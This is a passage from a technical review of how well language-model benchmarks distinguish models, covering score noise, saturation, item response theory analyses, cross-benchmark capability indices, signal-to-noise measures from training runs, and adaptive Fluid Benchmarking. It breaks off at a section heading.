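It has no allowance for noise, however. Five equally good models with a true accuracy of 91% would have scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on 500 items, and about 0.1 on 50,000. A standard deviation of 0.8 is less than chance would produce on the shorter test but clear evidence of real differences on the longer one. GPQA Diamond shows the same problem with real scores. The top five in Akhtar and colleagues' data scored between 82.9 and 87.7%, which is a standard deviation of 1.9 points. With 198 questions, chance alone would produce about 2.6 if the models took separate tests.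 (The survey's data sheet gives GPQA Diamond 564 questions, but its S falls in the high band with either number.)

One way to correct the measure is to subtract the noise. The variance of the observed scores is roughly the variance of the models' true accuracies plus the squared standard error of a score. A score near 90% on a 200-item test has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about √(4² − 2.1²), or 3.4 points.

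Like the score spread, the standard deviation depends on which models are included, and a long time window inflates it because models keep improving. Krakauer estimates that scores rose by 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. If models came out at a steady rate over one year and each scored exactly on the trend, the standard deviation would be 2.6 points on MMLU and 9.8 on MATH. MATH would seem to separate models much better, but only because older models trailed newer ones by more points on it.

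Krakauer's data are also sparse. They cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. About 30 of the models have an MMLU score, but only about 8 have one for the newer SWE-bench Verified. Missing scores make it hard to estimate a benchmark's ceiling. Krakauer fitted curves to the record scores over time and got ceilings of 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for the coding test HumanEval. No model can score 104%, and Agarwal and Jain list a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1%, which is already above the estimated ceiling.

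Krakauer's chart of these curves marks scores above 90% as the region where a benchmark stops separating models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue against any fixed threshold because separation depends on how closely the particular models being compared cluster. SNLI, for example, still separated models at around 90% and above. Few benchmark papers check whether the differences they report could be due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles in which only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

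### Older and newer tests in late 2026

Companies that rank models have been replacing their tests quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a combined score called the Intelligence Index, removed GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because models had saturated it. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now also lists MMLU-Pro, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam as retired. All of these were among the 60 tests in the survey. Humanity's Last Exam was retired because a refined version with 1,000 questions replaced it, not because models had saturated it.

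The table compares older tests with some newer ones. The November 2026 figures come from the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and their spreads all cover the same three models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Top score | Score spread |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | No recent score from the leading models | Unknown |
| MATH-500 | 99.2% (2025) | 1.0 point across the top five in 2025 |
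| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% (August 2026) | 4.2 points across the top fifteen in early 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% (August 2026) | 4.8 points across the top five in 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% (November 2026) | 17.0 points across the three models |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6% (November 2026) | 15.9 points across the three models |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% (November 2026) | 7.6 points across the three models |
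| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (November 2026) | 6.3 points across the three models |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (November 2026) | 20.5 points across the three models |

FrontierSWE v2 and FrontierCode 2.0 are coding tests. FrontierCode 2.0 grades a model on whether a software project's maintainers would accept its change. Anthropic's table includes neither SWE-bench Pro nor SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified because its grading was faulty and models had been exposed to it in training.

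The spread is wider on all five newer tests than on the older ones, but the rows come from different models and dates. Comparing the same models across tests is fairer. Agarwal and Jain give scores on two of these tests for Inkling, a large model with freely available weights, and Sarvam-105B, an Indian model. The two models are 8.5 points apart on GPQA Diamond (87.2% and 78.7%) and 34.8 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (46.0% and 11.2%). The first gap is about 2.3 standard errors and the second is about 30, partly because Humanity's Last Exam has far more questions. Some of the second gap could also come from the tools each developer provided.

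Sarvam-105B looks much closer to the best models on MATH-500 than on GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam. Its 98.6% on MATH-500 would place it third among the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data. On GPQA Diamond it is 15 points behind the best model in Agarwal and Jain's comparison, and on Humanity's Last Exam it is more than 50 points behind.

Part of the wider spread on newer tests comes from lower scores rather than better questions. The IRT formula implies that the same difference in ability produces a smaller difference in scores near 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. If all items had the same difficulty and discrimination, and nobody could guess, making the test easy enough for Claude Fable 5.2 to score 94% would raise GPT-6 Astra's score to about 88%, reducing the gap from 17 points to about 6.

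A wide spread can also be mostly noise. Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench-Science have similar spreads, at 17.0 and 15.9 points. But Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so the gap between the best and worst of the three models is about 13 standard errors. Terminal-Bench-Science has only 70 tasks, so the gap would be about 2 standard errors if each model tried each task once. The order of the top two models is even less certain, since GPT-6 Astra trails the leader by 6.5 points, or less than one standard error. The real noise is probably a little smaller, because a score of 74.6% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 70 and is therefore likely an average over several runs.

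Tests built from long, realistic tasks often have few questions, because each one is expensive to write and grade. The set of hard physics problems that Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index in October has 40 questions. Such tests may have better questions than the multiple-choice exams they replace but, with so few of them, still be worse at separating two models of similar ability.

### The Remote Labor Index

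The Remote Labor Index has the widest spread in the table. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had commissioned from freelance professionals, using the original briefs and files. In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring redone with a differently cut stone, and realistic images of the new ring in two kinds of gold. The score is the share of projects in which judges rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

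*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The benchmark therefore hardly separated the agents, which all scored within 2.5 points of each other at the bottom of the scale, as on Test C. Better models ended this stagnation. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, far ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

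The leader's 20-point advantage is too large to be luck. With scores at these levels, 40 projects would be enough for it to reach 1.96 standard errors. Confirming the half-point difference between the other two models would take about 50,000 projects, so they are tied for practical purposes. A single figure for the spread between the best and worst models doesn't show how many of the models in between can be told apart.

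### The same test with different models

Adding the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, widened the spread of scores on the Remote Labor Index from 3.4 points to 23.4. The other three models in Anthropic's table are so close that it would take about 1,000 projects to show that the best of them beats the worst. They include Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%. The projects and the grading were the same with and without Fable 5.2, so a benchmark's discriminative power depends on the models being compared as well as on the test.

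Adding Fable 5.2 changed the spread on Humanity's Last Exam less, from 10.5 points among the other three models to 17.0 points among all four. The test could already separate those three, and the new model only extended the range.

The saturation index S of Akhtar and colleagues can change sharply when a single top model enters or leaves the ranking. Suppose five models score 41, 21, 21, 21 and 21% on a test with 400 items. The gap between first and fifth gives an S of about 0.14, which indicates low saturation. If the leader's company withdraws its model and another that scores 21% takes its place, S rises to 1. In both cases, the test can't help a buyer choose among the models at 21%.

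Changing the tests in an index can affect the gap between models as much as changing the models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model (one that anyone can download now or soon) grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, is the top open-weights model with 46.

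The gap may be larger because the old mix was too easy to show a real difference, or because the new mix gives more weight to work the closed models happen to be good at. Private questions may have contributed too. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and if the open-weights models had gained more than the closed models from seeing public questions in training, they would lose more from the change. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they don't show which questions the models got wrong.

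## Question-by-question analyses: which datasets hold informative questions

Researchers who have each model's answer to every question can estimate how much each question helps to separate models, and then compare whole datasets. Vania and colleagues did this in 2021 for 29 English datasets that test reading comprehension, inference or common sense. They fitted one IRT model to all the answers, so the questions' difficulty and discrimination are comparable across datasets.

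### Twenty-nine datasets and 18 models

Vania and colleagues trained 18 models on each dataset and tested each model after 1, 10, 25 and 50% of the training and at its best, so every item has 90 answers. Twelve of the 18 models were versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million to 1 billion words. The researchers included these weak models because IRT can fit badly when all the models are strong.

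An item can separate weak models from strong ones and still be useless for comparing the strongest. Vania and colleagues therefore introduced a score called locally estimated headroom (LEH), which is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL-v2. With the IRT formula given earlier, the slope is:

LEH = α(1 − γ)q(1 − q), where q = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ* − β)))

Here θ* is the best model's ability, and α, β and γ are the item's discrimination, difficulty and guessing rate. The slope measures how much the chance of a right answer would rise for a slightly better model. Like Fisher information, it is close to zero for items that are far too easy or far too hard for the best model. LEH therefore differs from headroom in the ordinary sense, because a test that every model fails has plenty of room for higher scores but an LEH near zero.

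To compare datasets, Vania and colleagues used the LEH value that a quarter of a dataset's items exceed. Three datasets came out highest:

- Quoref asks about passages in which the reader has to work out who or what a word refers to.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.
- MC-TACO asks about times and durations, such as what time of day the Beatles gave a press conference.

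SNLI, MultiNLI and CommitmentBank, three tests of inference between sentences, had low LEH values. Their items were also easy for the models, so the low values mean that the models had mastered most of the items, not that they were stuck on them. The result for CommitmentBank is the least certain because its test set has only 28 items.

The five datasets in which a model answers by marking a stretch of the passage had the highest item discrimination. Only one of them, Quoref, was also in the top three for LEH. Vania and colleagues suggest that this format may discriminate well simply because it allows far more possible answers than a multiple-choice question. High discrimination therefore doesn't show that the format is a better test of understanding.

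Vania and colleagues had the impression that newer datasets did not have harder or more discriminating items, but they report no statistical test of this. The three datasets that rank highest on LEH all date from 2019, as does CommitmentBank.

### LEH and the human gap

For the 22 datasets with a human baseline, Vania and colleagues also compared LEH with the gap between the scores of people and RoBERTa-Large, one of their two best models. The correlation was 0.21, so the gap accounts for about 4% of the variation in LEH.

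With only 22 datasets, the correlation estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 0.58, so there may be no relationship or a moderate one, but a very close one is unlikely. Noise in the gaps may also have weakened the correlation. WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, has the largest gap at 21.2 points, but that gap amounts to only 11 of its 52 test items.

The table shows the gaps for ten of the datasets.

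| Dataset | RoBERTa-Large | People | Human gap | LEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.2 | Outside the top three |
| MC-TACO | 55.9 | 75.8 | 19.9 | Top three |
| PIQA | 77.6 | 94.9 | 17.3 | Outside the top three |
| Quoref | 78.7 | 93.0 | 14.3 | Top three |
| HellaSwag | 84.1 | 95.6 | 11.5 | Top three |
| CommitmentBank | 90.5 | 95.8 | 5.3 | Among the lowest |
| MultiNLI | 89.7 | 92.0 | 2.3 | Among the lowest |
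| SQuAD2.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 | −4.7 | Outside the top three |
| ARCT | 86.7 | 79.8 | −6.9 | Outside the top three |
| NewsQA | 57.8 | 46.5 | −11.3 | Outside the top three |

The datasets with the highest and lowest LEH partly fit the idea that a large gap goes with high LEH. The top three have gaps of 11 to 20 points, while MultiNLI and CommitmentBank have small gaps. But WSC and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, have large gaps and are not in the top three.

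A weak correlation makes sense because the two measures depend on different items. Every item that people pass and the model fails widens the human gap, no matter how far the item is beyond the model's ability. LEH is high only for items whose difficulty is close to the best model's ability. Suppose people pass every item on a test, while the best models easily pass half and have no chance on the rest. The human gap is then 50 points, but the LEH of every item is close to zero.

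NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, shows how the scoring rule can distort the gap between models and people. Exact-match scoring gives credit only for an answer with the same words as the answer key, so "in Paris" gets nothing when the key has "Paris". People score 46.5% and RoBERTa-Large scores 57.8%. The model trained on more than 76,000 NewsQA questions, so it probably learned where the annotators tend to start and end an answer. Its 11-point lead is therefore poor evidence that it reads news better than people do. Even so, NewsQA was among the five datasets with the hardest items and the five with the most discriminating items. All the models failed about 16% of its items, however.

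The model also outscores people on ARCT, a test of reasoning about arguments, but the dataset is known to contain artefacts, which are accidental patterns that can give away the answer.

The 0.21 figure relies on LEH, which estimates how well a dataset would separate slightly better models, not how far apart the models' scores were. The study also had no human-baselined dataset like Test C, on which people score 100% and every model scores near zero. It is therefore evidence that the gap to human scores is a poor guide to how useful a dataset is for comparing strong models, but only for the language models and datasets of around 2020.

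### Eleven benchmarks and the models of 2024

Such results go out of date quickly. In 2021, HellaSwag was in the top three for LEH, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, had some of the hardest items. When Zhou and colleagues analysed 11 benchmarks with more recent models, these two were the easiest.

Zhou and colleagues used 41,871 items and 12 models. Eight of the models were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and four were deliberately weak. They estimated the item properties with a neural network and added a fourth, feasibility, the highest chance that even a very strong model could have of answering correctly. The table shows where seven of the 11 benchmarks rank by the average of their items, with 1 as the highest.

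| Benchmark | Difficulty | Item discrimination | LEH | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| TheoremQA | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU | 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| MATH | 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| ARC-Challenge | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The rankings for discrimination and Fisher information are close to opposites, with a rank correlation of −0.82 across all 11 benchmarks. Fisher information rises with the square of discrimination (α), but an item with high discrimination is informative only about models near its own difficulty. If a model is 2 units above an item's difficulty and can't guess, an item with α = 1 gives 0.105 units of information and one with α = 3 gives only 0.022. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably ranks so differently on the two measures because its items separate weak models from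 strong ones sharply but are too easy to separate the strong ones from each other.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether choosing items better would improve the ranking of models. As a reference, they combined two public leaderboards on which people vote for the answer they prefer. Among the strong models, the ranking from all 41,871 items had a Kendall correlation of only 0.24 with the reference. The reported correlations fit a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs, in which case the two rankings agreed on the order of 13 pairs. Using only the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information raised the correlation to 0.90, which corresponds to agreement on 20 pairs. The standard deviation of the scores also rose, from about 3 points to more than 5.

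Choosing 1,000 items by discrimination instead left no measurable spread among the strong models. With the weak models included, the same choice doubled the standard deviation, from about 21 points to 42, so a test designer who looked only at the overall spread would have picked items that could not measurably separate the strong models.

The improvement from 13 pairs to 20 is large, but Zhou and colleagues chose the items using answers from the same models they then ranked. A test on new models would be more convincing. Votes also reflect what people like in an answer, which isn't always accuracy.

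Their feasibility estimates also need caution. They took low feasibility in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA as a sign of badly designed questions. But a question that all 12 models fail could be either faulty or very hard, and it's impossible to tell which from the models' answers alone. Agarwal and Jain's figure of 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in 2026 suggests that most of the questions the earlier models failed were hard but sound.

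### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Researchers often have only total scores, and leading models may have no benchmark in common with older ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with both problems by treating a whole benchmark as if it were a single item:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the IRT formula without guessing, with C for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty and α for the benchmark's slope.

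Models that took several benchmarks allow comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 60% on an old test, a middle model scores 90% on the old test and 20% on a new one, and a new model scores 70% on the new test. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is 1.8 units above the old one, and the new model is 2.2 units above the middle one, which puts the new model 4.0 units above the old one. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 99% on the old test and the old model about 4% on the new one, so neither test alone would measure the difference well.

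Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The research group Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The slope shows how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Between models at 140 and 150 on the index, the expected score rises by 47 points on ARC-AGI and only 20 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is nearly saturated for stronger models, so between 160 and 166 the formula gives a difference of about 3 points on ARC-AGI and 8 on WeirdML.

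Test designers can influence the slope by choosing how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, questions of similar difficulty make a test precise over a narrow range of ability. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but few of them match any one model's ability, so the results are noisier.

The method works worst for new benchmarks that nearly every model fails. A model that scores 2% is 3.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 1, but only 1.9 units below if the slope is 2, and scores near zero give little information about which slope is right. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would stay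 the same.

Even on a joint scale, the ranking of leading models remains uncertain. In mid-2026 data from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 has an index value of 158.6 (interval 156.4 to 165.9) and Claude Opus 4.8 has 158.3 (interval 154.6 to 165.9). Overlapping intervals don't always mean that two models are tied, because some of the uncertainty may affect both in the same way. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which estimates ranges of plausible values for all the unknown quantities together. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

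Researchers can also place people on such a scale, which turns a human gap in percentage points into a difference in ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) does this for several groups of people, with separate scales for different kinds of ability. It estimates that the best models have probably passed average people on fluid intelligence but are still behind human experts. However, four of its ten runs settled on a different placement of the human groups, which shifts the projected dates for models to pass them by a few months to years.

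### Few models and many items

Item estimates depend mainly on how many different models have answered. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking one model the same question repeatedly may reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test-taker. The 90 answers per item in the 2021 study have a similar weakness, because they come from only 18 models, 12 of which share a design.

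With few models, an item can look highly discriminating by luck. Suppose six of 12 models pass an item by chance. The probability that they are the six strongest is 1 in 924, so among 41,871 such items about 45 would seem to separate strong and weak models perfectly. For a perfect split, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of α grows without limit. A selection of the items with the highest α will therefore include many of these lucky ones.

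This probably explains much of the instability that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found on AdvBench, where the most discriminating items kept only 28% of their discrimination with other models. On HarmBench, which also tests whether models refuse harmful requests, the figure was 38%, and limiting extreme estimates raised it to 76%. The full study had up to 192 models, far more than either dataset comparison above.

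Zhou and colleagues checked the stability of their estimates by refitting on random subsets of the items with the same 12 models. The correlations with the original estimates were 0.74 or higher, but this can't show whether another 12 models would give similar results. Vania and colleagues refitted without their four strongest models, and the datasets' LEH values had a correlation of 0.955 with the originals. That is reassuring, though the two fits shared 70 of the 90 answers per item, and Quoref and HellaSwag were among the five datasets whose values changed most.

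Comparisons between datasets should be more reliable than estimates for single questions, because averaging over many questions reduces random error, but the choice of models can still bias these comparisons.

A question's discrimination can also change with its wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested more than 100 models on translated questions and found that discrimination was much less consistent across languages than difficulty or guessing rates. The average rank correlations between languages were about 0.5 for difficulty, 0.35 for guessing rates and 0.1 for discrimination. Noise is probably not the main reason, because estimates from two separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language.

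In the same study, the researchers kept the most informative half of the items in Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, and tested whether it ranked new models in the same order as the full set. The median rank correlation was 1.00 when they chose items by difficulty alone and 0.83 when they also considered discrimination. This doesn't contradict the gain that Zhou and colleagues found, because Zhou's team compared their rankings with human votes instead of scores on the full test. But a more detailed IRT model won't always choose better items.

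### Models that do better on some items than their ability predicts

Under IRT with a single ability, a stronger model has a better chance than a weaker one on every item. Real models depart from this pattern even across whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than their formula predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, and some scored lower on SWE-bench Verified.

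The same happens with newer models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index value of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on the software scale Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company that wants a coding model could choose the wrong one by looking only at the overall index.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 individual items from BIG-Bench Hard. Besides estimating each model's ability and each item's difficulty, they placed the models and items on a shared map. The closer a model is to an item, the better its predicted chance of answering correctly. Two models with the same ability can therefore have different strengths.

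Items close together on the map often had the same correct answer. For example, the 250 items of a navigation task formed two separate groups, the 145 whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes". On a task about humorous changes to names, two versions of a Mistral model got 109 and 113 of 250 items right, but one was about 30 points ahead on items whose correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead where it was C.

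An item may therefore seem difficult partly because its correct answer is one that models tend not to choose. Vania and colleagues had noticed something similar in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the answer was "False" for all of the 20 hardest items and "True" for 19 of the 20 easiest.

These tendencies can change a ranking. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from doing better on items with particular correct answers, and subtracted it. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 items moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. Some of what they subtracted may have been real skill, since items with different answers can also differ in content. But the pattern was stronger when the grading compared option labels such as A and B than when it compared the options' full text, so at least part of it came from the scoring method.

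## Experiments on training runs: when score spread predicts a correct ranking

A leaderboard can show that one model scored higher than another, but usually no independent evidence shows which is better. Training experiments can provide that evidence. A developer choosing between two sets of training data often trains a small model on each, then trains a large model on the set that gave the better score. If researchers train large models on both sets, they can check whether the set that gave the better small model also gives the better large one.

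Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, ran this check with 30 benchmarks. They used models trained on 25 text collections, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of collections that the small models put in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. Random guessing would score about 50%. The study also includes models with up to 32 billion parameters, but this check did not use them.

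### Signal, noise and their ratio

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The model's test score moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next even when the model has almost stopped improving. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points. This checkpoint noise comes from changes in the model itself, so it is separate from the noise caused by the choice of test questions or by randomness in the model's answers.

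Heineman and colleagues define three quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score)/mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoint scores/their mean

signal-to-noise ratio = signal/noise

They also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Scores on benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also varied more across these runs (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). Checkpoint noise is therefore a proxy for how much scores would vary if a developer repeated the whole training run, and it takes less compute to measure.

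In one comparison, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU have almost the same signal (0.056 and 0.054), but CommonsenseQA has more noise (0.01, against 0.004 for MMLU). Their signal-to-noise ratios are therefore 5.6 and 13.5. If the average score on both tests were 50%, the best and worst models would be about 2.8 points apart on each, while a single model's score would typically move by 0.5 points between checkpoints on CommonsenseQA and 0.2 on MMLU.

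If the 25 models' true scores were evenly spaced, noise of that size in the small models would put about 15% of pairs in the wrong order on CommonsenseQA and 6% on MMLU. Predicting the order of the largest models from the scores of 150-million-parameter models got 31% of pairs wrong on CommonsenseQA and 11% on MMLU. Some of the extra errors probably come from noise in the large models' scores. Others may be real reversals, where one text collection is better for small models and another for large ones, which the ratio can't detect.

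Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well across the benchmarks. The ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.791, which means that it accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise, because a model's score hardly changes between checkpoints, but it also has little signal, because models trained on different datasets score much the same. ARC-Challenge separates the models more, but its scores also vary much more between checkpoints.

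The remaining 37% matters when choosing between two particular tests, because the one with the higher ratio can be the worse predictor. At 1 billion parameters, HellaSwag has a ratio of 11.8 and ARC-Challenge has 6.6, but the models with 150 million parameters ordered 74.3% of pairs correctly on HellaSwag and 83.3% on ARC-Challenge.

Heineman and colleagues chose their definition of signal after trying more than 20 measures of spread, so the correlation may be slightly too high. But the best measures performed similarly, and the standard deviation divided by the mean predicted decision accuracy almost as well as the range did. Measures of how evenly the scores were spaced barely predicted it.

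### Three ways to improve a test

Heineman and colleagues first tried dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. They ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by their ratios and kept the top 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping six topics of AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, raised it by 5 points. Longer tests are not always better, since a sample of 1,000 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, gave higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU. But dropping subjects changes what knowledge a test covers, so this method suits a developer choosing training data better than someone who wants to know what a model can do.

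They suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because the expected number by chance is about seven, and ten or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The second method is to average a model's score over its last few checkpoints. For a combined score on all 30 benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77%. The gains on single benchmarks were much smaller, and on some, decision accuracy fell slightly.

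The largest improvements came from scoring by probability instead of marking answers right or wrong. The researchers give the model a question and calculate how probable it finds the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer)/length of the answer in bytes

Suppose the answer is "Paris", which is five bytes long. A model that gives it a probability of 1/32 scores 5 bits over 5 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. A model that gives it 1/4 scores 2 bits over 5 bytes, or 0.4 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. If both models write "London", ordinary marking gives both zero, but the probability score still shows that the second model was closer.

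The table compares the two kinds of scoring. The ratios come from models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy measures predictions made with models of 150 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Ratio, right or wrong | Ratio, probability | Decision accuracy, right or wrong | Decision accuracy, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
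| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The gains were large on mathematics and programming, where small models fail almost every problem and so score close to zero whatever data they were trained on. SQuAD and BoolQ show that the ratio alone is not a reliable guide. BoolQ has the highest probability-based ratio in the table, but small models' scores on it still put more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

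Decision accuracy also compares small and large models on the same kind of score. The 95.3% on MBPP therefore shows that small models' probability scores predict large models' probability scores, but it doesn't show that they predict which large model writes more working programs. A model can solve a programming task with code that looks nothing like the reference answer, and doing so doesn't raise its probability score.

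The Allen Institute for AI, where Heineman and colleagues work, used these methods to build Olmo 3. The developers measured the ratio on the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and on ten external models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between favouring "yes" and favouring "no", which changes many answers at once. They kept CruxEval, which asks a model to predict what a program does, but left it out of the average because its scores were noisy. For small models they used bits per byte.

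### Fluid Benchmarking

Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues developed, reduces noise by giving each model different questions. It works like a computerised exam that gets harder when a student answers correctly:

1. Researchers estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the past answers of 102 models.
2. The program gives the new model a first question, which is always the same.
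3. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability.
4. It then picks the unused question with the most Fisher information at that ability.
5. When it reaches a set number of questions, it reports the estimated ability instead of the percentage correct.

The last step is necessary because the percentages can come from questions of different difficulty, which makes them not comparable. Suppose all questions have the same discrimination, and one model gets half of its questions right at a difficulty of −1 while another gets half right at +1. Both score 50%, but their estimated abilities are about −1 and +1.

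Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models' training runs. They measured variance by adding up the sizes of the rises and falls in a model's score during training and dividing by the net change, so a score that climbs steadily gets about 1. They measured validity by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. For example, they paired MMLU with ARC-Challenge. The rank error is the average number of places by which the prediction was off.

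| Questions | Method | Variance | Rank error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random questions, percentage correct | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| 100 | Random questions, percentage correct | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| 100 | Random questions, estimated ability | 17.8 | 10.6 |
| 100 | Fluid Benchmarking | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| 500 | Random questions, percentage correct | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| 500 | Random questions, estimated ability | 10.9 | 8.4 |
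| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 4.9 | 8.3 |

The middle rows for 100 and 500 questions show the effect of each part of the method. Most of the gain in validity comes from reporting ability instead of percentage correct, while most of the drop in variance comes from choosing questions to suit the model.

The same split appears when Fluid Benchmarking is compared with fixed sets of questions that other researchers selected. The closest rival, metabench, uses an average of 143 questions per benchmark. With the same number of questions, Fluid Benchmarking had a rank error of 8.6, against 8.7 for metabench, and a variance of 5.5, against 17.9. Fluid Benchmarking therefore gives much steadier scores than a well-chosen fixed set, but they are barely more valid.

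Fluid Benchmarking also avoids most faulty questions, because questions with wrong official answers often have low discrimination. Its 100-question MMLU sessions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 when questions were chosen at random.

It can also find differences where percentages have levelled off. During the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no consistent rise, while its estimated ability kept improving. The questions still contained useful information, but a random sample included too many that the model found easy. However, a smoother upward curve does not prove that a ranking is correct, and Hofmann and colleagues did not test whether small models' rankings held for larger ones.

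### How far the results apply to frontier models

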